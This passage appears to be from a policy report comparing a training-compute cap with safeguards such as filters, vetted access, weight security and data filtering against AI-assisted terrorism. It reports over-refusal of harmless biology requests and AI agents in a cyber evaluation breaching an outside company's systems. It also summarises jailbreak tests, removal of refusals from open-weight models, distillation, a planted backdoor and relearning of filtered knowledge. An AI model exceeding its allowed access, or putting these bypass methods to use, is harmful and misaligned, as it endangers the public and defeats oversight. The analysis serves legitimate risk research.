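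None of these percentages can be used directly as s, because s measures the share of expected loss prevented, not the share of requests or plotters stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards stop 99 percent of novices and half of expert groups. If expert groups make up 5 percent of plotters, safeguards stop about 97 percent of plotters. But if those groups also account for 60 percent of the expected loss, s is 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.70. That is below the 0.75 at which a cap broke even in the earlier example. Controls on materials could raise s, though they too may work better against novices.

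### Reserving a capability for vetted users

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent example of a company releasing a model while withholding some of its capabilities. OpenAI judged that Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human guidance. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the September release, OpenAI said it would limit advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first, then follow with Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders.

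OpenAI measured how often Astra completed several kinds of security work with and without this special access.

| Type of work | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. OpenAI still blocks some work for Daybreak Blue users, and Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

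These results support the premise that a model can have a capability that most users can't reach. But they cover only ordinary requests for help, and attackers would try other methods. When OpenAI tested Astra with cyber jailbreaks, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its own searches, OpenAI also found new jailbreaks that drew out help with attacks, and it then took steps to block them. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt.

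OpenAI has a similar programme for biology, Trusted Access for Biology Research. It admits organisations rather than individuals, after checking each organisation and its intended use. Approved users can get help that could also serve a weapons project, but OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests.

### What legitimate biology pays

The public restrictions cover much normal science. OpenAI's filters may block help with troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus or improving a method for growing a toxin, and researchers have good reasons to do both. Refusals could therefore delay some treatments that AI might help discover.

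In SecureBio's test, Astra refused about 17 percentage points more of the harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it also allowed fewer of the harmless ones, 95.3 percent compared with 99 percent. OpenAI's own figures show a smaller increase in refusals of harmless biology requests, from 1.1 to 2.2 percent.

A filter with a low average refusal rate can still refuse a small group of users often. Anthropic's figure of 0.05 percent covers all its traffic, most of which has nothing to do with pathogens. If biologists sent 1 percent of requests and received every refusal, the filter would refuse 5 percent of their requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that the check on internal activity flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their filters did.

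Vetted access can relieve much of this burden for established laboratories, but a small institute in a poorer country may find it harder to prove its credentials. Qi Haotian fears that broad limits would create this kind of disadvantage. A biologist whom a filter refuses can still rephrase the question, apply for vetted access or ask a colleague. Under a compute cap, nobody would have the next model, which might have helped with the research.

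### Keeping the weights secret

Refusals, filters and account checks protect the public only while the host controls the model, so a theft of the weights would defeat them all.

OpenAI says it encrypts saved copies of Astra, restricts access to them, limits outgoing traffic from its systems and has programmes to detect spies and disloyal staff. These claims do not come from an outside test, so a government has much less evidence about theft of the model than about jailbreaks, although a theft would do more lasting damage.

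There are reasons to doubt the leading companies' security. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The agents were attacking an outside company rather than stealing weights, but the incident showed that a leading developer's isolation measures could fail. OpenAI has since tightened them. Models that can find unknown flaws in protected systems may also make weight theft easier, although defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first.

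Most terrorist groups probably could not steal weights from a well-guarded data centre, or easily run a very large model if they did. They would more plausibly get the weights from a state or criminal group that stole them and later leaked, sold or shared them.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by collecting a large number of its answers and training another model on them. The new model may then have those abilities without the original's safeguards. Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of attempting this through almost 29 million exchanges with Claude. The main defence is account monitoring, which apparently did not stop the alleged attempt before it reached that scale.

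### When other providers are less careful

A plotter can realistically seek out the least protected model, because safeguards vary widely between providers. When the AI Security Institute tested two recent models from different companies, its experts took 30 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and at least ten times as long to break the other's. Simple jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests to make bioweapons less reliably than American models did.

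Protection can also vary between one company's models. Without filters, Astra refused 97.3 percent of high-risk biological jailbreak prompts, while the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refused 85.8 percent and 73.8 percent of the same prompts. OpenAI treats both cheaper models as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. A plotter who doesn't need the best model might therefore have more success with a cheaper one.

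Safeguards don't necessarily improve as models become more capable. The AI Security Institute compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attack, and found that capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. The strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort a company put into them. This is encouraging for governments that want to set minimum standards, because a company that falls short can usually do better, but it also means that a careless company could offer a very capable model with poor protection.

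The number of companies whose models need safeguards will probably grow, because the cost of building a model with any given ability has fallen quickly. The Institute therefore doubts that anyone can ensure good safeguards on every model above a certain level of capability. It sees strong safeguards on the leading models as a way to gain time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious users can easily get it. Governments could use this period, sometimes called an "adaptation buffer", to tighten controls on materials and prepare for outbreaks. Its length depends on how soon a less careful developer catches up.

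## What tests show once model weights are published

Someone who runs a downloaded copy of a published model on their own hardware can do so without a filter, has no account that can be closed, and leaves no logs for investigators. The developer also can't recall the copy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) calls the release of weights irreversible for these reasons and argues that developers need to be much clearer before release about which attackers they are testing for.

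Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can keep logs and run its own filters. But a user who dislikes those filters can switch to a less careful host or run the model themselves. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises a joint paper in which Microsoft and Nvidia say a provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable" once other people hold the weights. People can also, at modest cost, remove the refusals that a developer trained into an open model, though this sometimes makes the model less capable.

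A plotter with a private copy therefore faces only controls on materials, plus the police. In the earlier example, a cap broke even when downstream measures removed 75 percent of the expected loss, so controls on materials would have to remove that much on their own. They could remove less if the published model was also less useful than the best closed one. For example, if they stopped 60 percent of the risk, the total reduction would still reach 75 percent as long as the published model gave no more than about 63 percent of the help that the best closed model would give without safeguards (1 − 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.75). The risk therefore depends on both how willing open models are to help and how useful that help is.

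### How willing models are: a pilot with 27 of them

In a pilot study in July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks AI-assisted plots, measured how readily AI models would help with terrorism. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation has catalogued. Testers made each request in three ways: with a stated wish to cause harm, with no stated purpose, and with a claim to be a researcher.

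About a third of the responses gave real help towards making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. To judge this, the organisation had software run equivalent web searches and compared the responses with what a competent person would have found. Models fully refused 57 percent of requests and answered another 15 percent after warning the user that the request was dangerous. Changing only the stated purpose, from harm to research, raised the compliance rate from 17 to 42 percent.

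Two of the 27 models were versions of open-weight models that outsiders had already modified to remove their refusals. Anyone could download them from public sites. They complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests.

These two percentages are not comparable with the overall third, because a model can comply and still give a useless answer. They do show that the stripped versions kept almost none of their developers' refusal training, though two models are a small sample. Among models with their refusals intact, whether a model was open or closed mattered less than one might expect. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, did best. A developer can evidently train an open model to refuse well, but the training protects the public only until somebody removes it.

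Each test in the pilot was a single question and answer, with no follow-up, no jailbreak and no second try after a refusal, so the figures probably understate the help a persistent user would get. But nobody tried to act on the answers. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the searches found. That count combines bombs with pathogens, so it is weak evidence about biological weapons, for which practical laboratory work has been the main obstacle.

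The organisation's director, who reported the results, opposes a ban on publishing weights and considers open models among the most valuable developments in AI. He wants developers to try removing their own model's refusals before release and to publish the results. If the refusals can be removed and the model is highly capable, he thinks a restricted release, or none, may be proportionate.

### How much the help is worth: OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

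OpenAI ran a similar test in 2025, before it published gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as a capable attacker could. They assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise and a computing budget of several million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

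Wallace and colleagues produced one version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and performed about as well as before on general tests. In separate runs, they trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and at hacking. The biology run started from a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss and included training it not to refuse. The model was also trained on specialist questions and to make better use of a web browser. They compared the result with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that also had its refusals removed, and with three open-weight models from China.

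| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of an attack | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experts' unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
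| Average of four tests by SecureBio | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |

The altered model beat the human expert baseline on long written answers but scored below it at finding errors in protocols. It scored below o3 on every hacking test and failed every simulated network attack unless the testers gave it hints.

OpenAI gave two main reasons for releasing gpt-oss. First, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High", OpenAI's threshold for meaningful help to novices. Second, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so publication would add little to what attackers could get. If anything, the comparison overstated gpt-oss's relative capability, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give the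 rival models the same extra training.

The study is worth copying, but outsiders can't fully check its conclusion. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI only partly followed a recommendation to publish clear criteria for "High", replying that it had registered thresholds internally but did not share them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. The study's attack scenario also left out some plausible routes to harm. For example, a biology company might extensively retrain the model for legitimate purposes and publish the result, which others could then misuse.

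Wallace and colleagues point out a weakness in their own comparison with existing models. If every developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases that each look harmless can lead to a dangerous model. Ten releases that each added two points to the best open score would raise it by 20 points, though no single developer would have made a notable difference. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

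OpenAI's conclusion also applied to an August 2025 model that fell just below its threshold. A year later, the company treated even its cheaper closed models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as able to give novices meaningful help. If an open-weight model reached the same level, OpenAI's first reason for releasing gpt-oss would no longer apply. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach "High" if AI kept improving at a similar pace, and wrote that continuing to release models safely would probably require new methods.

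### What is known about the open models of 2026

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was among the most capable open-weight models of mid-2026. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its hacking ability while Moonshot still hosted it. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a few days before the planned release of the weights. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released them under a custom licence.

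In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model a month earlier. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. In tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

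Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier in hacking, but UK AISI and CAISI also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, even while its developer was still hosting it. The American models had their safeguards switched off for the test, but the public versions have them on, so a hacker without special access might have got more help from the weaker Kimi K3. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so one success in ten probably overstates the danger to a well-run company.

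This evaluation did not cover biology, and published biological tests of the 2026 open models are scarce. Mindgard, an AI security company, found in July that it could get Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm to discuss biological weapons and offer further ideas. According to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*, Mindgard did not establish whether any of the information would work, so its test provides little evidence about uplift.

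*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), an independent audit, covered dual-use knowledge. It compared Moonshot's own service, with its filter on, with the published weights running on another company's servers without a filter. This is the right comparison for measuring what publication changes, but the two set-ups also differed in whether the model reasoned at length before answering, so it is hard to attribute any difference to the filter.

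RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* describes conversations with three 2024 models, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. Based on the quality of the written guidance, the researchers judged that all three were accurate on a difficult virology task, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used newer models, and novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices without it. Accurate text apparently helps beginners less than experts reading it tend to think.

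Governments have measured the hacking skills of a leading open model in some detail, but they have tested less for pathogen risks, which are the main argument for stopping a model before release. In the meantime, the size of a model like Kimi K3 offers some protection. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), far too many for a home computer, so an isolated amateur would need somebody to host it, though a group with money could rent the hardware.

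### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model not to use dangerous information it has learned. A developer could instead try to keep the model from learning that information at all, and then publish the weights at less risk. If this worked, states could address the risk from open-weight models without limiting training compute.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment. The team built a filter that searched every training document for terms connected with biological threats. In one version, a small classifier decided whether to remove each document that contained at least two such terms. A stricter version removed all of those documents, about 8 or 9 percent of the total. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute. The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from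 scratch, some on the filtered text and one on the unfiltered text.

O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test of biology relevant to weapons to measure what the models had learned. A model can score 46 percent on this test by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model couldn't compare the answers with one another. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

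The filtered models kept their general abilities, doing about as well as the unfiltered one on common sense, reading and dozens of academic subjects. The team also tested school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the filtered material. A vaccine researcher would therefore probably notice the lost knowledge, even if most other users didn't.

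O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed from their training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, whereas protections that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text, which can accidentally undo those added protections, did not give the models the missing knowledge either.

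Still, the test took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and an organised group could use much more computing power. The models were also tiny by current standards. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology it had kept.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if the user provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding a protection that disrupts the model's handling of such topics prevented this, but no combination of protections worked when the testers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

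How much filtering the training data helps depends on what the user lacks. Anyone who can find the right paper could read it without a model, but a beginner doesn't know what to look for, so filtering may still remove a good part of the beginner's uplift. An expert team already has the papers and wants a capable assistant to reason about them, which a filtered model can still do. That ability can be an advantage in a closed model, because the host can make a library of sensitive papers available only to vetted scientists, but once the weights are published, users can add any papers they like.

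OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology, roughly halving several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared the model with o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount. Halving the material is very different from removing it, since a model may learn most of what it needs from the half that remains. A developer's claim to have filtered its data could describe either, so a government would need to know what the developer removed and how it tested the result.

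Filtering training data looks less effective in specialised biology models, which learn from genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, left the genomes of certain viruses out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that further training could recover harmful abilities, and that the model could already support some predictions about viruses even without that training. This may be because viruses follow many of the same biochemical rules as the organisms left in the data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines filtering more systematically by training protein models of several sizes with different degrees of filtering and measuring the compute needed to restore lost abilities.

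Researchers disagree about why filtered language models are slow to relearn the material removed from their training data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges the explanation that the models have nothing left to recover. Two models can give identical answers to every question while their weights encode those answers in different forms, and the form affects how quickly further training changes the answers. The researchers reproduced the same apparent resistance using little compute by changing only the form of the weights in O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model. The delay may therefore reflect the form of the weights more than the missing knowledge. If so, an attacker who found a more convenient form might restore that knowledge much faster.

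The challenge does not overturn the original finding that the filtered models lacked the knowledge before any retraining, so a person who downloads such a model and only asks it questions gets less from it. It does cast doubt on how well filtering protects against a skilled attacker who retrains the model.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, try to make relearning harder still. Besides filtering the text, they interrupt ordinary training with steps that make the model worse at predicting the unwanted material. The model then needed more than 20 times as much additional text to reach the level of an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. They tested a one-billion-parameter model, using medical literature as a harmless stand-in. An obvious next test is whether the gain persists when the form of the weights changes.

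Developers have begun to apply the idea outside biology. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking-related data from the model's training while keeping general coding skills (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026)). The company planned to publish the weights by 4 November. An outside test comparing the model with Kimi K3 on the same simulated network would show whether a commercial developer can remove a skill from a very large model.

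*Deep Ignorance* gives states a reason to prefer rules on training data to a compute cap, if its results hold in larger models. Such rules take little compute to follow and don't affect most uses. But they are also open to safety arbitrage, because a plotter can choose an equally capable model from a developer that didn't filter its data. Filtering also can't change models that people have already downloaded, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that knowledge is hard to remove from a model once learned.

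### What can still stop an attack after release

A published model usually reaches users through other companies. Websites store the files, and hosting firms run the larger models for paying customers. These companies could refuse to carry versions with the safeguards removed, or check who rents hardware to run them. Some would not cooperate, and none could control a copy on a private machine, but the largest models need hardware that normally only businesses own.

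*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a Belfer Center paper published by Casper, Kamachee and colleagues in October 2026, examines how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack using AI. It closes with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur. Because the predictions were made in advance, a real attack would count as evidence for or against the paper's account of which mistakes matter. Governments can't use them to estimate how likely an attack is.

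*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle way between banning open weights and leaving them unregulated. Under its proposal, security agencies would set up teams to watch for misuse of AI models, rehearse attacks with open ones and share what they learn across borders. It also recommends tighter control of sensitive biological databases, laboratory equipment and the ingredients of chemical weapons. These controls would be sensible even without AI, though the record of Resolution 1540 suggests that many states would struggle to carry them out.

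### The benefits of open weights

A rule against publishing capable models would have costs of its own, which belong in K along with those of a cap.

Outside scrutiny is the best-supported benefit of publishing weights. Researchers can examine and alter an open model without asking its developer, and much of what is known about the weaknesses of safeguards comes from this work. Because O'Brien and colleagues published their models, critics could test within about a year the explanation for slow relearning. But scrutiny is limited because developers who publish weights often keep the training data secret. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a copy of one of Alibaba's open models. The researchers warned that almost nothing an ordinary business runs would detect it.

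The defensive argument for open weights is that more people can find and repair weaknesses if everyone has good tools. Moonshot says that open models help organisations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Zhang is doubtful, because an attacker needs only one success while a defender has to protect every point of entry. He cites early polling of experts who expect attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term. The argument is weaker for biology, because a new vaccine has to go through trials and manufacture before it protects anyone, whereas a programmer can repair a software flaw on the day a model finds it.

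Independence from foreign suppliers probably matters most to governments. In June 2026 an American order barring foreigners led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for all its users, and a hospital or ministry abroad that relied on it could only wait. With an open model on its own servers, it could have kept working under its own country's law and kept its data at home. Most states will never train a leading model, and by an estimate Zhang cites, the best open models trail the best closed ones by only six months to a year. Such states could lose more from a ban on open weights than from a compute cap that left existing models in use.

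A rule that restricted only hazardous training data would preserve most of these benefits. A ministry that wants to translate documents or repair its software doesn't need a model trained on ways to make a virus spread more easily. The rule would mainly hurt virologists in countries with few laboratories, who would have to rely on vetted access to a foreign company's model for help that an unfiltered open model could have given them.

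## Whether a compute cap would keep the capability from spreading

A compute cap cannot undo the release of a model, but it could stop a developer from training a stronger one that would be dangerous to release. That protection lasts only until somebody can build the same capability with less compute than the cap allows. The length of the delay therefore depends on how far open-weight developers are behind the leading developers and on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls.

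### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best models of any kind. They used Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. For each day from January to late May, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The open-weight models scored 8 points lower on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Under a stricter rule, which required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag was six months.

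The real lag may be longer. Edwards and Emberson point out that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A lag of anywhere from four months to a year is plausible.

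Government tests of hacking ability give similar figures. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June, matched a closed model released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found a gap of about four months in hacking, and about six months in overall capability. The gap may have widened a little since then. As of October, Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3.

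None of these comparisons measured help with pathogens, and AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities. Epoch's general index offers a rough indication. OpenAI treated GPT-5, which scores 150.0 on the index, as "High" in biology when it released the model in August 2025. Kimi K2.6, whose weights Moonshot published in April 2026, scores 151.6. The difference is well within the margin of error, and OpenAI's label was a precaution, so this doesn't prove that Kimi K2.6 can help a novice. But if biological ability roughly follows general ability, then within nine months of GPT-5's release anyone could download a model with the level of ability that had worried OpenAI.

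By the same reasoning, an open model comparable to Claude Mythos 5 could appear between October 2026 and mid-2027. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as past its threshold for known weapons in June 2026, so governments that waited for a closed model to cross a threshold would have roughly four to twelve months to prevent an open one from following. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 took seven months to negotiate, even though it required no inspections.

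### How long a ceiling would hold

Developers keep reducing the compute needed to train equally capable models by improving algorithms and data. Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who measured how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. A middle estimate is about six, with a range from 1 to 50. Scher has separately estimated 16 to 60. Peter Barnett of MIRI accepts the whole span from 3 to 60 in *The Closing Window*.

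If a capability needs C FLOP today, the cap is T and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the capability fits under the cap after

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g) years.

If a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and the cap is 10²⁴, C/T is 100. At g = 3, t is 4.61/1.10, or 4.2 years. The table also covers a looser cap and the level of 10²² FLOP, below which the 2025 draft requires no approval.

| Yearly gain (g) | Years until it fits under 10²⁵ | Years until it fits under 10²⁴ | Years until it fits under 10²² |
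|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

A ceiling of 10²⁷ would not delay this capability. A ceiling of 10²⁴ would block it indefinitely if efficiency did not improve (g = 1, the bottom of the middle estimate's range).

The formula assumes that the gain stays constant after the cap begins. The gain would probably slow, because developers discover many improvements through experiments on large clusters, and some improvements only help large models. The formula also assumes that the compute needed for dangerous biological skills falls at the same rate as the compute needed for the general abilities behind the estimates. Nobody has measured that rate for biology, and it could be higher or lower, since practical laboratory knowledge may depend more on scarce data than on compute.

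How soon a capability fits under a cap depends on the compute it requires at the start as much as on how fast that requirement falls. A capability that first appears in a very large model may not need one that large. In Epoch's data, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scores 147.4 and took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though Epoch labels that estimate speculative. Less than seven months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly 86 times less. The difference probably reflects both progress in methods and how the two companies spent their compute, but a regulator who took Grok 4's total as the requirement would have greatly overestimated it. If 5.8 × 10²⁴ is the true requirement, a similar model would fit under a 10²⁴ cap after 1.6 years at g = 3 and about one year at g = 6.

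An older pair of models gives a slower rate. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024 with 3.3 × 10²⁴. Compute fell by a factor of 6.4 in 21 months, or about 2.8 a year. DeepSeek-V3 also scored higher, so the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell even faster. A factor of three a year is therefore closer to a cautious minimum than to a central estimate, and the 4.2 years at the top of the table is optimistic unless something slows the research.

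### Why the drafts restrict research too

For this reason, Scher and colleagues would limit research as well as training. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, they note, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to keep the same assurance, and eventually ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7 on its own, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

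The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts work on more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Inspectors would approve runs above 10²² FLOP only if they used methods from an agreed list, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research. States would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which makes such restrictions conceivable, but they say these restrictions would normally be a bad idea.

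If the rules reduced the yearly gain to 1.5, the capability in the table would take 11.4 years to fit under a 10²⁴ cap, which is a real delay. But K would then include the lost research as well as the lost models, and a government can't check what a rival's mathematicians are working on as easily as it can count chips. Terrorism is a weak argument for restricting this research, because most of it would never have helped a terrorist.

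Developers can also improve a model after its first long training run. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai attributed every gain in GLM-5.3 to post-training on GLM-5.2's base model. GLM-5.3 then led the open-weight models on Epoch's index of hacking ability. The 2025 draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training would have prevented these gains only if Z.ai had used more compute than that.

### Biological models need less compute

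Specialised biology models take far less compute to train than the leading general models. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter per token. The largest version of Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, one token each, so its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Model | What it learns from | Training compute (FLOP) |
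|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | DNA | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Proteins | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | DNA | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-5 | Mostly text | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative estimate) |

The two largest biological models slightly exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the smaller Evo 2 model used a tenth of that limit. A cap of 10²⁵ would permit all three. The 2023 US executive order accounted for the lower compute used by biological models. It set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times lower than its general threshold.

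Neither treaty draft has a lower ceiling for biology, and the 2025 draft is more lenient there. It encourages research for specific applications, including drug discovery, and lets the technical body approve runs for medical technology that exceed the ceiling. Scher and colleagues have good reason for this, because a protein model isn't going to escape human control and might help to cure diseases. But a cap designed to prevent superintelligence could therefore exempt the models most directly relevant to designing a new pathogen.

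This gap in coverage matters more when the user is an expert. A DNA model produces sequences, not advice, so a novice who can't grow cells gets little from one. An expert team might use it to explore changes to a virus and then ask a general model to help interpret the results. The gap is therefore most serious for novel weapons, where a compute cap otherwise has its best chance of helping.

### Learning from a stronger model

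Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, as Anthropic accused Alibaba of attempting with Claude. A count of the new model's training compute leaves out the compute that went into the stronger one. In 2025, DeepSeek compared two ways of making a 32-billion-parameter open model better at mathematics. The model scored 47 percent on a competition test after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6 percent after training on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model.

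Training a model on even a huge collection of answers takes little compute. If each of the almost 29 million exchanges in the Alibaba case contained 1,000 tokens, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP by the same rule of thumb. That is below the level at which the 2025 draft requires approval, and about a twentieth of its ceiling on post-training.

A cap would still limit distillation indirectly. A model trained on another model's answers rarely outperforms it across all tasks, so if no one may train a stronger model, there is nothing stronger to copy. But people could keep copying the closed models existing when the cap began, since both developers and treaty drafters want those to stay in use. Filters also help, because a closed model that refuses questions about pathogens gives an imitator few answers to learn from. The copy may then have much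 of the original's general reasoning but less of its dangerous knowledge.

### Weights that are already public

A cap would not stop people from using weights that are already public, as Scher and colleagues concede. *The Closing Window* notes that the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

A cap that began in late 2026 would therefore leave plotters with whatever help Kimi K3 and its predecessors can give. The tools people build around a model, such as search and software for running long tasks, could also keep improving without further training.

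Illegal training is a smaller worry for terrorism than for superintelligence. Terrorist groups use models that others have trained rather than training large ones themselves, so under a cap, a dangerous capability would most likely reach them through a company that lawfully trains a model below the limit and publishes it.

### The best case for a cap

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (August 2026) that once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch every place where someone could run it, instead of only the places where someone could train it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few.

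If the world had ten million advanced chips, they could form at most 1,000 clusters of 10,000 chips, but up to 1.25 million servers of eight. Inspectors would also have to check what each server was doing, since running a model for a drug company looks much the same from outside as running it for a poisoner. Barnett concludes that it would be "far less costly to avoid training dangerous models at all".

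A state also cannot easily undo a mistake. Developers train large models on many chips and save copies along the way, so a government that ordered a company to delete a model could not prove to a rival government that every copy was gone. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. He also doubts that anyone will recognise the point of no return in advance, and would rather act early than wait for clear evidence.

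This reasoning is strong for dangerous capabilities that no model has yet. The comparison between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5 suggests that a cap may come too late to keep help with known weapons from spreading. The case is better for novel weapons, because Anthropic judged in September 2026 that even its strongest models fell short of replacing the rarest experts. A cap agreed before any model reached that level might keep the capability from becoming public, at least until more efficient training made it achievable within the cap.

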